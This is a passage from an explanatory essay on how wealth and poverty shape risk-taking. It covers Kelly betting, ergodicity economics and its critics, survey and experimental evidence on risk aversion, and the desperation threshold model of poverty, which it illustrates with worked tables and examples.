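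The next table shows the results for people who start with 60,000 and flip the coin 100 times. The "typical" fortune is what a player has after 50 wins and 50 losses, and half of all players do at least as well.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average fortune after 100 flips | Typical fortune after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98,800 | 85,000 |
| One twelfth | 137,600 | 90,900 |
| One sixth | 313,000 | 60,000 |
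| 25% | 709,000 | 16,900 |
| 50% | 7,890,000 | Less than 1 |

A person with logarithmic utility starts to accept the flip at a wealth of 60,000, of which the 10,000 stake is one sixth. The two thresholds match because multiplying fortunes corresponds to adding their logarithms, so the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest also maximises average logarithmic utility. The owner of 20,000 would be staking half of her wealth, and if she did so repeatedly she would end up with almost nothing. Under Kelly's rule she would stake about 1,667, and she would need 120,000 to stake the full 10,000.

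Fixed stakes pose a different danger, because a poor person may have to stop playing before she can win back her losses. Suppose several people with no income apart from their winnings each keep staking 10,000 for as long as they can cover it. Someone who starts with 20,000 has a 72% to 82% chance of eventually being unable to continue. The chance is about 20% for someone who starts with 100,000 and less than one in ten million for someone who starts with 1,000,000.

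In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann use a repeated coin toss to show how the average result can differ from the typical one. Each toss multiplies everything a player owns by either 1.5 or 0.6, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. If four players start with 1,000 each and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two tosses, they end with 2,250, 900, 900 and 360. Their average has risen to 1,102.50, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131,500, but the typical player has about 5. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous fortunes keep the average high. A player who could bet just a quarter of her wealth each round would typically gain about 0.6% a round.

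### Does growth replace utility?

Peters and Gell-Mann think examples like this undermine the usual theory of choice. They argue that an average over possible outcomes describes what happens to a large group that shares its winnings, whereas a person betting alone should care about how fast her own wealth grows over time. The average across many players equals one player's average over a long period only for quantities that physicists call ergodic. If bets add or subtract fixed sums, changes in wealth are ergodic, and she should maximise expected money. If bets multiply her wealth, changes in its logarithm are ergodic, and she should maximise those. Bernoulli's logarithm would then describe how wealth grows and have nothing to do with the pleasure of money. Peters and Gell-Mann also reject the idea of an isolated bet: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again."

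This approach, called ergodicity economics, attributes differences between people mainly to their situations. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) quotes Peters as saying, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". In practice, the approach often gives the same advice as expected utility theory. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that a growth maximiser and an expected-utility maximiser behave identically whenever the latter's utility function matches the way wealth changes, so the dispute is about people whose utility functions don't match.

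The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the growth rule in the 1970s, when some investment theorists recommended it to everyone with a long horizon. He argued that a strategy can be almost certain to leave a person richer in the end and still be wrong for her. With the square-root utility that Cramer used, a woman should stake one sixth of her wealth on every flip of our coin, however many flips remain. Her typical fortune never grows, but she values the small chance of a very large one enough to accept this. With the more cautious curve −1/w, she should stake only about 4%, again for any number of flips. Kelly's bettor will very probably end up richer than both of them eventually, but neither was trying to maximise her chance of finishing richest. It can also take a long time for growth to become likely. A person who stakes one twelfth each time needs roughly 1,300 flips to have a 95% chance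 of being ahead of where she started, and few people make that many decisions as large as buying a house.

Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those that a single person faces once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. They also give an example in which the growth rule is badly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces one of two processes for three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with less than a cent. In each round, the second has a 99.99% chance of multiplying her wealth by 10, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000, which leaves her with almost nothing. The first process has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose the second, which gives her a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million.

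After tens of thousands of rounds, the second process would have ruined nearly everybody, so a defender of growth could reply that three rounds are not a long run. But that reply means the rule needs a long horizon. The example is equally a problem for logarithmic utility, which also ranks the first process higher. Doctor and colleagues also make the more practical objection that a single growth rate ignores how people spend money along the way, want to avoid sharp drops in income, and need more while they are raising children. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, interprets the whole programme as growth-rate maximisation, an idea older than expected-utility work on investing over time.

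Growth therefore can't replace utility as an account of what people should want. But it does take into account the later opportunities that a loss takes away along with the money, which a one-off calculation leaves out. Experimenters have tested whether people actually consider these lost opportunities.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, studied 18 people in Copenhagen over two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned what each of a set of images did to their wealth by watching it change. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied wealth by factors from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images. Each pair was a bet with an even chance of either image's effect. The researchers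 paid participants by applying ten randomly selected bets from those they had chosen.

Maximising growth requires a relative risk aversion of 0 on the first day, when outcomes were added to wealth, and 1 on the second, when they multiplied it. If people had a stable utility function, the figure would be the same on both days. Meder and colleagues estimated about 0.15 and 1.15, and the figure rose for every participant. Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it paid out separately, although participants received only a final sum, which the experimenters kept within limits. Multiplied outcomes are harder to judge than added ones, and people tend to avoid bets whose odds are unclear, so confusion alone might have made participants more cautious on the second day.

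Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed 81 people the actual numbers instead of images. Each choice was between a safer and a riskier bet with the same expected value. A visible clock made people choose the safer bet more often when the bets multiplied their capital, but had no detectable effect when the bets added to it. They concluded that quick, intuitive choices favour growth. However, only the six people who finished with the most won cash prizes, which rewards gambling, and respondents with more time to think may have noticed this.

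*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment that addressed several objections to the Copenhagen study. The analysis covered 58 people, who saw their wealth change after every decision and were paid in proportion to what they had at the end. The group's relative risk aversion was about 0.10 when bets added to or subtracted from wealth and 1.06 when they multiplied it. As in the Copenhagen study, it rose for every participant. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

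The shift now looks solid, although Peters is one of the authors and Oliver Hulme worked on both experiments, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable. Its cause is less certain. Participants had to show that they could rank the images, but they could do this without understanding how multiplications compound. Someone who feels that doubling and halving cancel out will choose as a growth maximiser does, whether or not she cares about growth. People follow the rule less closely when they choose their own stakes. In a betting game by Haghani and Dewey, cited by Skjold and colleagues, players staked about 15% of their money on average, with wide variation, when 20% would have made it grow fastest. Participants in the Copenhagen experiments could not leave with less money than they brought, so we can learn little from their choices about how people bet when they could lose their own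 money.

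## Do people take more risk as they get richer?

Most of the evidence suggests that richer people risk larger sums, so absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. Researchers still disagree about whether richer people also risk a larger share of their wealth, which would mean that relative risk aversion falls too. The answer seems to depend on whether studies compare rich people with poor people or follow the same people as their wealth changes.

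### Comparing richer people with poorer people

Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella carried out the Italian test of background risk in 2008. They used a survey that asked 8,135 households the most they would pay for an imaginary security with an even chance of gaining ten million lire (about 5,000 euros) or losing whatever they had paid. This is the same problem as finding Bernoulli's largest acceptable stake.

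Guiso and Paiella used each answer to estimate the household's risk tolerance, which is one divided by its absolute risk aversion. Households with 1% more resources had about 0.7% more risk tolerance, an elasticity of about 0.7. An elasticity of 0 would mean constant absolute risk aversion, and 1 would mean constant relative risk aversion. At 0.7, a household with twice the resources would risk about 62% more money in a small bet, but about a fifth less as a share of its resources. So richer Italian households had lower absolute risk aversion but higher relative risk aversion. Households with uncertain incomes or poor access to credit were also more cautious, as the theory of background risk predicts.

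The security was imaginary, though, and people may be bolder with imaginary money. Charles Holt and Susan Laury showed this in 2002 by asking people to choose between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. People became more cautious when the prizes were multiplied by 20 or more and actually paid, but not when the larger prizes were imaginary. A person with constant relative risk aversion who thought only about the prizes would have made the same choices at every scale. But nobody in this experiment became richer before choosing, so we can learn from it how people respond to larger stakes, but little about the effect of wealth.

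*Do the Wealthy Risk More Money?* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2005) also used real money. It compared 21 students at a public school in a low-income part of Barcelona with 21 at an expensive private school. Each student was to receive one of seven sums, worth between about $3 and $100, with a 20% chance of losing it. Before learning which sum they would receive, students decided for each of the seven whether to insure it for 20% of its value.

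| Sum at risk (pesetas) | Less wealthy students who did not insure (of 21) | Wealthy students who did not insure (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 7,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 4 | 2 |

The insurance cost exactly as much as the expected loss, so anyone with a concave utility curve should have bought it, however rich they were. The experiment therefore measures how many students would gamble without being paid for the risk, but it doesn't measure either kind of risk aversion. Wealthy students gambled more often with the four smaller sums and less often with the three larger ones. The surprising reversal at the larger sums is based on only 15 decisions to gamble, 11 by less wealthy students and four by wealthy ones. Also, the students could lose only money the experimenters had just given them.

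The results of other comparisons within countries vary. Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance*, cite five studies in which people with higher incomes were more willing to take risks, three with mixed results, and three that found no relationship, including Hans Binswanger's experiments in rural India, published in 1980.

### Did wealth make people bold, or did boldness make them wealthy?

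Even a strong correlation between wealth and risk-taking would be hard to interpret, because some people get rich by taking risks. Suppose 800 people start with 60,000 each, and 400 of them never gamble. The other 400 each bet half of what they own on a fair coin toss that pays 1.2 times the stake, and do this three times. If wins and losses occur exactly as often as expected, the result is as follows.

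| Wealth after three flips | Number of people | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 245,760 | 50 | Gambled and won three times |
| 76,800 | 150 | Gambled and won twice |
| 60,000 | 400 | Never gambled |
| 24,000 | 150 | Gambled and won once |
| 7,500 | 50 | Gambled and never won |

A researcher who surveyed the richest 200 people would find only gamblers and might conclude that money had made them bold, although nobody's attitude to risk had changed. The poorest 200 are gamblers too, so selection could also make people in the middle look unusually cautious. Selection can have the opposite effect if cautious people save more in case of a bad year and end up richer than people who worry less.

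Bouchouicha and Vieider point out that labour economists mostly assume that risk tolerance affects income by influencing which jobs people choose, while development economists mostly assume that income affects risk tolerance. Income and risk tolerance could each affect the other.

Chiappori and Paiella (2011), in *Relative Risk Aversion is Constant*, point out that comparing different households can test whether relative risk aversion is constant only if people's preferences are unrelated to their wealth. Researchers can correct for education, age and family background, but not for an unmeasured taste for risk. Chiappori and Paiella therefore used panel data, which record the same households repeatedly, so that each household's lasting taste for risk cancels out. When a household's financial wealth changed, the share it held in risky assets hardly changed, and the small effect was not statistically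 significant. This was also true of households whose income had changed a lot.

### Following the same households

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, tested a more specific prediction on American households surveyed between 1984 and 2003. Some economic models assume that people need to keep their spending above a floor, which may come from habit, basic needs or commitments such as a mortgage. Under these models, people should hold a larger proportion of their wealth in shares as they get richer. Suppose a woman has 100,000 in cash, bonds and shares, and needs 50,000 in safe assets to cover her floor. If she puts the rest into shares, they make up 50% of the total. If her wealth grows by 10% and her floor stays the same, she should hold 60,000 of her 110,000 in shares, or 54.5%. Her relative risk aversion falls as she gets richer,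 as it does for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth above a floor.

The survey data didn't show people taking more risk as they got richer. Among households that already owned shares, a 10% increase in wealth between 1984 and 1999 would have changed the proportion of a portfolio held in shares from 50% to 49.87%. The estimate for 1999 to 2003 was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked whether households adjusted later, and their largest estimate implied that a 10% gain in one period would raise a 50% holding to only 50.4% in the next. These households therefore behaved as if their relative risk aversion were about constant.

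Wealth had a clearer effect on whether people owned any shares. In the earlier period, 10% more wealth made a household without shares about one percentage point more likely to buy some. This could happen even if relative risk aversion were constant, because owning shares takes some time and money however few a person owns. Suppose owning shares is worth 1% of a person's savings each year after allowing for the risk, and the fees and effort are equivalent to losing 100 a year. Someone with 8,000 in savings should not buy shares and someone with 12,000 should, even though they have the same attitude to risk.

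A constant share in risky assets is also weaker evidence of constant preferences than it seems, because many households barely manage their investments. Suppose a man has 50,000 in shares and 50,000 in cash, and inherits another 10,000 in cash. If he does nothing, the proportion in shares falls to 45.5%. If his shares had gained 10,000 in value instead, the proportion would have risen to 54.5%. His wealth grows by the same amount in both cases, and we can't infer from either change how much risk he wants to take.

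Brunnermeier and Nagel calculated how each household's proportion in shares would have changed if it had bought and sold nothing. For every percentage point of change they predicted, the actual proportion changed by about 0.75 points. Even among households that reported trading, the figure was about 0.65. Some people probably forgot to report trades, which would make them seem more passive than they were, but Brunnermeier and Nagel doubt that this explains most of the inertia. So the flat relationship between wealth and the proportion in shares counts strongly against the large swings in risk-taking that the floor model predicts, but it is weaker evidence that people deliberately kept the proportion constant.

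Breunig and Freestone (2019) also failed to reject constant relative risk aversion in a study of the share of wealth that Australian households held in risky assets, after correcting for measurement error. But this doesn't prove that relative risk aversion is exactly constant. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) instead takes a set of choices that fit expected utility theory and calculates the smallest amount by which risk aversion must vary with income to explain them. If that amount is zero, a utility function with constant absolute or relative risk aversion can explain the choices.

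People who lend money through an online platform make a new decision each time they invest, so inertia should matter less. Paravisini and Rappoport (2013), in *Risk Aversion and Wealth*, estimated risk aversion from each investment on a person-to-person lending site. This let them separate lasting differences between investors from changes in one investor's behaviour, and allow for changes in beliefs. For example, an investor who becomes more pessimistic about borrowers when house prices fall could seem more risk-averse. Relative risk aversion, measured against income, averaged 2.85 with a median of 1.62, so investors differed widely.

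People who lent money to strangers online became more risk averse after their housing wealth fell. Paravisini and Rappoport interpret this as evidence that relative risk aversion falls as wealth rises, which conflicts with the results from household surveys. Active choices like these lenders' are a better guide to what people want than portfolios they have left alone, but people who choose to lend this way may not be typical. A fall in the value of one's home may also have a different effect from a gain of the same size.

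### Swedish twins and lottery winners

Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini (2014) compared Swedish twins, who share much of their upbringing and some or all of their genes. The twin with more financial wealth tended to put a larger share of it into risky assets, which suggests that relative risk aversion falls with wealth. Comparing twins removes many of the differences that make ordinary rich and poor people hard to compare, but it can't completely rule out the possibility that the richer twin became richer by taking more risks.

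Lotteries come close to an experiment because luck decides which players win. Joseph Briggs and colleagues (2021) compared winners with other Swedish players who had the same chance of winning. Among people who had owned no shares before the draw, a prize of $150,000 raised the probability of owning some by 12 percentage points. It didn't affect whether existing owners still held shares. Lottery players may like risk more than other people do, but this can't explain the difference between winners and losers.

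The lottery result is good evidence that money itself brings some people into the stock market. It doesn't show whether relative risk aversion falls as people get richer, because the cost of investing could produce the same effect. The effect is also much smaller than standard models predict. Most people who owned no shares would still own none after winning $150,000, so lack of money explains only part of why poorer people stay out of the market.

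### Why do richer people buy more insurance?

If richer people are more willing to risk a fixed sum, they should be less willing to pay to insure it, as with Bernoulli's merchant. Armantier (2021) explains that investing adds risk and insuring removes it, so anything that makes people more willing to take risk should increase investment and reduce insurance.

In *Wealth and Insurance Choices*, Gropper and Kuhnen (2025) studied the records of 63,000 customers of an American financial firm and found that wealthier customers had more life insurance, even after allowing for how much money their dependants would need. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that an extra dollar of financial wealth went with $2.25 more home insurance cover and 68 cents more term life cover, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period.

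Wealthier customers also held more of their money in risky assets, so they weren't more cautious about everything. If anything, they paid slightly more for each dollar of cover, so cheaper insurance can't explain the pattern either. Gropper and Kuhnen also found that wealthier customers had less stable incomes, spending and financial wealth, so they may have needed more protection against background risk. They may also have had more to lose if someone sued them, and the link between wealth and property cover was indeed stronger in states with larger expected payouts from civil lawsuits.

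Poor access to cash could also stop people from buying insurance. They pay for it now but may need it only later, so in a model that Gropper and Kuhnen attribute to Adriano Rampini and S. Viswanathan, insurance is a form of saving. Suppose two women with logarithmic utility will each have 20,000 to spend next year, but face a 10% chance of losing 8,000 of it. Insurance against the loss costs 800, payable today, and neither can borrow.

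| Money to spend this year | Utility lost by paying 800 now | Expected utility gained next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 20,000 | 0.041 | 0.051 |

The first woman should refuse the insurance and the second should buy it, although they face the same loss and have the same utility function. The first woman is poorer and needs the 800 more urgently now than she expects to need the insurance next year, so her refusal doesn't mean that she likes risk.

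Differences in background risk, legal risk, access to cash, financial knowledge and price are plausible explanations, but according to Gropper and Kuhnen, together they explain only a small fraction of the relationship. The relationship also appears when the researchers follow the same customers over time, so lasting differences in personality can't fully explain it.

The evidence is stronger for life insurance than for home insurance. Gropper and Kuhnen adjusted for home values using average prices in the owner's postal area, so a rich customer with an unusually expensive house could appear to have bought extra cover when she had only insured a more valuable building. They also saw only the policies sold by the firm that supplied the data. If wealthier customers bought more of their policies from that firm, they would look better insured than they really were. Insurance choices are still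 hard for the simple theory to explain, but they are a poor measure of risk aversion when people differ in how much they have to protect and how easily they can pay the premium.

### Richer people take more risk, but richer countries take less

In paid experiments with 3,025 people in 30 countries, Vieider, Chmura and Martinsson found that people in poor countries accepted more risk than people in rich ones (*Risk attitudes, development, and growth*). The researchers called this a paradox, because within countries people with higher incomes tend to take more risk. A later analysis of 2,939 people in 30 countries, l'Haridon and Vieider's *All over the map* (2019), also found much greater risk tolerance in poorer countries. Ferdinand Vieider worked on both studies, so they aren't independent tests.

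The experiments mostly used students, who in a poor country may come from unusually privileged families. The paradox might therefore come from comparing the elite of one country with ordinary people in another. Vieider, Chmura and colleagues (2014), in *Within- versus between-country differences in risk attitudes*, ran experiments in two Chinese cities and on two Ethiopian campuses, and found little difference within either country. Vieider, Martinsson and colleagues (2018), in *Risk preferences and development revisited*, tested Vietnamese farmers. On average, the farmers were neutral towards risk, which made them more tolerant of it than typical Western participants. Farmers with higher incomes were less risk averse, but wealth made no difference.

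Bouchouicha and Vieider ran the broadest test, using representative surveys of about 107,000 people in 78 countries. Respondents rated how closely they resembled someone who values adventure and taking risks. A person whose income was one standard deviation higher than other people's in the same country scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on this question. But a country with ten times the average income of another scored about 0.26 standard deviations lower. Both effects remained, though smaller, after the researchers corrected for age, education, inequality, political institutions and geography.

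People who like adventure may still be unwilling to gamble with money, so the researchers also asked the question of 455 people in the Indian state of Karnataka and offered them an even chance of winning 450 rupees or nothing. Each extra point on the six-point scale went with a certainty equivalent (the sure sum a person values as much as the bet) about 8 rupees higher. The difference between the lowest and highest answers was therefore only about 42 rupees, for a bet with an expected value of 225. National averages on the question also matched the results of the earlier paid experiments reasonably well across 23 countries. This suggests the question is a relevant measure of willingness to gamble with money, though it has a lot of noise.

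One explanation comes from a model by Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos, in which parents pass their attitude to risk on to their children. In very poor societies, risk-tolerant people have more children, so their attitude becomes more common. As a country gets richer, children become more expensive relative to other things, and risk-tolerant people start having fewer children sooner than others do. Rich countries went through this change earlier, so the model predicts that a smaller proportion of their people are now risk tolerant. Within any one country, though, risk-takers can earn more on average, for instance by starting businesses.

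Bouchouicha and Vieider found some support for this. In rich countries, risk-tolerant people had clearly fewer children than others, while in poor countries the difference was much smaller. According to the model, risk-tolerant people also once had more children than others, but the evidence for that is weak. The estimates implied it only where average income was below roughly $2,900 a year, and only six of the countries were that poor. Present-day family sizes also can't directly show how populations changed over many generations.

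The survey gave less support to Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti's explanation that parents deliberately encourage their children to take risks when entrepreneurs earn much more than employees. Risk tolerance had no stable relationship with the extra income of the self-employed. Risk tolerance was higher in countries that had grown quickly over the previous 20 years, but this link disappeared once Bouchouicha and Vieider allowed for differences in institutions.

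Conditions in poorer countries might also encourage risk-taking directly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Older Adults Are Bigger Risk Takers in High-Poverty Countries*, the researcher Rui Mata suggests that people have to compete harder where resources are scarce. Dohmen and van Landeghem (2024), in *Inequality and Risk Preference*, found that people in 76 countries were more willing to take risks where incomes were more unequal, perhaps because they compared themselves with richer neighbours. Inequality can't explain the whole paradox, because people in poorer countries still reported more risk tolerance after Bouchouicha and Vieider corrected for it.

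## Does poverty make people avoid risk or take it?

Within a country, richer people tend to take more risk, but lottery spending in the United States shows the opposite pattern. Adults in the poorest 1% of zip codes spend about $600 a year on lottery tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted by Du Buisson de Courson (2026) in *The desperation threshold*. State lotteries return only about 70 cents on average for every dollar spent on tickets. These figures don't prove that poverty makes people gamble, since people also buy tickets for fun or because they misjudge tiny chances, but they cast some doubt on the idea that poverty only makes people careful.

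The economist Abhijit Banerjee argued in *The Two Poverties* (2000) that researchers held two inconsistent views of poverty, which he called "poverty as vulnerability" and "poverty as desperation". In the first view, poor people avoid risk because they have just enough to live on and could not cope with a loss, while in the second they take risks because their situation can hardly get worse. Either condition could keep people poor, because vulnerable people turn down investments that would pay off on average, and nobody will lend to desperate people, who have little reason to repay.

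### Paying most of the rent

With logarithmic utility, a person becomes more cautious about losing a fixed sum as their wealth falls, all the way down to zero. The desperation threshold model changes the utility curve at low levels of wealth. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) point out in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* that people cannot always meet a basic need a little at a time. For example, a tenant who pays 90% of her rent can still be evicted.

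Suppose five women each have to pay 15,000 in rent arrears this month or face eviction. Keeping her home is worth 20 units of utility to each woman, and every 1,000 she has left after paying adds one more unit. If she loses her home, her utility is zero, however much money she has. Each can take a bet that wins 12,000 or loses 10,000. The last column shows how likely a win must be before she accepts.

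| Owns before the bet | If she declines | If she loses | If she wins | Chance of winning she requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Evicted | Evicted | Keeps her home | Any chance at all |
| 14,000 | Evicted | Evicted | Keeps her home | Any chance at all |
| 20,000 | Keeps her home | Evicted | Keeps her home | 68% |
| 30,000 | Keeps her home | Keeps her home | Keeps her home | 45% |
| 100,000 | Keeps her home | Keeps her home | Keeps her home | 45% |

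The two poorest women will lose their homes if they do nothing, so they should accept the bet even with a one-in-ten chance of winning, when its expected value is −7,800. The owner of 20,000 can pay her rent if she doesn't gamble, so she should refuse unless the expected value is at least about +4,900. The two richest women can pay whatever happens, so they should accept any bet that is favourable on average. A woman with only 2,000 could not pay even if she won 12,000, so this bet can't help her. If she can't find one with a large enough prize, Du Buisson de Courson expects her to give up.

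The model also depends on utility ceasing to fall at some point below the threshold, because otherwise the poorest women would still have plenty to lose. This is plausible if neither someone with 50 nor someone with 100 can afford food or shelter, or if the poorest can default on their debts, leave town or fall back on public assistance. In 1979, Paul Rubin and Chris Paul made an evolutionary argument for it. They argued that people whose income is too low to support a mate and children already have almost no chance of reproducing, so that chance can't fall much further.

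Most people have several needs, and some landlords will wait, so the model usually has a steep slope instead of a sudden jump. To test it on survey data, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, used the function

u(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + x/50,

where x is the distance from the threshold and the last term applies only above it. Moving from −4 to −3 adds about 0.03 to utility, moving from −1 to 0 adds 0.23, and moving from 3 to 4 adds 0.05. Extra money therefore matters most around the threshold, which gives the curve an S shape. It is convex below the threshold, so the risk premium there can be negative, and concave just above it.

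Poor people should also differ from one another more than rich people do. Suppose two women each own 14,500, but one owes 14,000 in rent and the other owes 15,000. The first should demand about a 63% chance of winning, while the second should accept any chance. If both owned 100,000, the difference in rent would not affect their choices. A poor woman might also give opposite answers a week apart if an unexpected bill arrives in between.

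The threshold can also be a level of wealth. In a 2007 model by Travis Lybbert and Christopher Barrett, households above a certain level tend to get richer, and those below it tend to sink into poverty. A small gain or loss near that level can change a household's future, so people should avoid risk just above it and take risks just below it.

### A small bird before nightfall

Behavioural ecologists reached the same idea by studying animals that may starve. Hummingbirds feed every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk, and a bird that makes just a few poor choices may not have enough energy to survive until morning (Bateson, 2002). In 1981 David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that has to collect enough food before dark.

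Suppose a bird needs 30 units of energy to survive the night and has time for one more feeding. One patch always provides 4 units, and another is equally likely to provide 8 or nothing. A bird with 27 units is certain to survive if it feeds at the steady patch, but has an even chance at the variable one. A bird with 24 units will die if it feeds at the steady patch, so it should choose the variable one, where it has an even chance of surviving. The two patches provide the same amount on average, so the best choice depends only on how much energy the bird already has.

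*Energy budgets, risk and foraging preferences in dark-eyed juncos* (Caraco, 1981) found a switch of this kind in experiments with these small North American birds. Other biologists have tested versions of the idea on bees and even plants. The logic of the bird's choice is sound, but many animals don't seem to follow it. When Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the animal research in 2013, they found little consistent support for the predicted switch.

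### Giving up profit for safety

Poor farmers may give up a lot of income to avoid risk. Mark Rosenzweig and Hans Binswanger (1993) studied Indian villages where a farm's profits depended on when the monsoon arrived. Where its timing was less predictable, poorer farmers chose safer and less profitable investments. Rosenzweig and Binswanger estimated that making the monsoon's arrival one standard deviation more variable would reduce average profits by about 35% for the poorest quarter of farmers, 15% for a typical farmer and almost nothing for the richest quarter.

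Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak (2014) tested a similar caution in northern Bangladesh, where many families go hungry while they wait for the rice harvest. They offered randomly chosen households about $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if someone left temporarily to look for work. The offer persuaded 22% of households to send someone, and those families consumed significantly more. One and three years later, after the payments had ended, households that had received the offer were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely than the others to send someone.

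If migration was so worthwhile, why had these families not tried it before? The researchers suggested that a family near subsistence can't afford to waste the fare, and can only find out whether migration will work for it by sending someone. But this explanation did not fit well when they put numbers into it, because families who planned ahead should have been able to save for a ticket. A much larger version of the programme also failed to increase migration in 2017.

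The Indian and Bangladeshi studies are good evidence that caution can be expensive for the poor. But diminishing marginal utility, combined with limited access to credit, could also make people this cautious. To test what is distinctive about the desperation threshold, researchers have to find people below it.

### Farmers and herders who switch

Howard Kunreuther and Gavin Wright (1974) compared farmers in Bangladesh, who could grow rice to eat or jute to sell, with farmers in the nineteenth-century American South, who could grow corn or cotton. Jute and cotton often earned enough to buy more food than the farmers could have grown on the same land, but their prices were unpredictable. A family's food supply varied two to three times as much from year to year with jute as with rice, and four to five times as much with cotton as with corn. In both places, large farms used a greater share of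 their land for the riskier crop than medium-sized farms did, but the smallest farms also used a large share for it.

In the model, farmers with very little land gamble on a good price because they can't grow enough to feed a family anyway. The historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch argued that local merchants in the American South insisted on cotton as a condition of lending. The poorest farmers were least able to refuse, so they may have grown cotton because their lenders required it rather than because they wanted to gamble.

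Ruth Mace (1990) studied African herders who could keep camels, which survive drought well, or sheep and goats, which are riskier but more profitable. She and Alasdair Houston had calculated that very poor households should keep only sheep and goats until their herds reached a critical size, and then start buying camels. Three of the four groups clearly did this, and the results for the fourth were ambiguous. But a camel costs as much as many goats, so some of the poorest households may have been unable to afford one.

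Researchers can avoid this problem by offering everyone the same bets. Bram Tucker (2012) offered 340 adults in rural Madagascar real bets worth up to about a day's pay. People who could not rely on having enough food took more risk, even after he allowed for differences between villages and ethnic groups. In Bogotá, Gustavo Caballero (2010) calculated how much income people needed to avoid malnourishment, then offered bets worth up to 23% of a month's wages. People just below that income took more risk. The test was unusually direct because he based the threshold on nutrition rather than on the choices he was trying to explain, but it included only 87 people.

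John Dillon and Pasquale Scandizzo (1978) studied 130 small farmers in Brazil. Sharecroppers accepted more risk in hypothetical choices than landowners, who were better off, but within each group, those with higher incomes accepted more risk. Farmers were also more cautious when the worst outcome would leave them without enough to live on.

### Thresholds in the laboratory and before payday

In a laboratory, researchers can set the threshold themselves. Cynthia Pietras and Timothy Hackenberg (2001) asked three American adults to collect points by pressing buttons, and paid them only if they reached a minimum number in each round. One button gave a fixed number of points and the other an unpredictable number. Participants preferred the fixed button when it would earn enough points, and switched to the unpredictable one when it would not. In a larger experiment by Sandeep Mishra and Martin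 Lalumière (2010), 115 Canadian students had to collect enough imaginary apples to "survive the week" and earn $2. They chose trees with less predictable yields more often when the safer trees were likely to leave them short.

Du Buisson de Courson reports that experiments like these almost always find the predicted switch. In most of them, the same person switches when conditions change, so personality can't explain it. But the experimenters pay nothing to anyone who misses the target, so even someone who only wants to earn as much as possible on average should switch. The experiments therefore show that people can recognise a threshold and respond sensibly to it, but not whether rent and food create similar thresholds in people's lives or how often people are below them.

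Payday studies are closer to everyday life because many people run short of money at the end of the month. Mika Akesaka and colleagues (2023) found that Americans and Japanese who depended on a monthly payment became more willing to take risks shortly before it arrived. But the researchers asked about imaginary bets with lifelong consequences, and being short of money for a few days is a poor reason to gamble with a lifetime's income. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that being short of money puts people in a risk-taking frame of mind that also affects unrelated decisions. That may be right, but then the model would no longer explain these choices as a sensible response to need.

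Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) compared relatively low-income Americans before and after payday and found no difference in risk-taking. They paid out some of the bets, but the winnings were too small to cover anyone's rent, so the threshold model doesn't clearly predict a difference here. The studies used such different bets that neither result can confirm or refute the other.

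### A year of monthly surveys in France and Britain

De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle looked for both caution and desperation in the same group of people. They used monthly surveys of 232 French and 240 British adults, which ran for a year from September 2022. On average, participants completed about ten of the twelve surveys. The sample was not representative of either country, but it overrepresented people with low incomes, which was useful for studying poverty.

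The researchers measured each person's resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with the cost of housing, water, energy and local taxes. The subjective measure combined three questions about how likely participants thought they were to become destitute, lose a suitable home or lose a suitable job. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.27.

To measure risk-taking, the survey offered an imaginary bet with an even chance of winning €800 or nothing. Participants chose between this bet and a sure sum, which rose in steps of €100 from €100 to €700. A person who cared only about expected value would choose the bet three or four times out of seven. Some people never chose the bet, even when the alternative was only €100. Others chose it more than four times, so they turned down at least one sure sum larger than the bet's expected value of €400.

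| Monthly answers | Never chose the bet | Chose the bet more than four times | Average number of bets chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6.0% | 2.31 |
| Highest 5% by the objective measure | 10.4% | 6.2% | 2.47 |
| Lowest 5% by the objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% | 1.94 |
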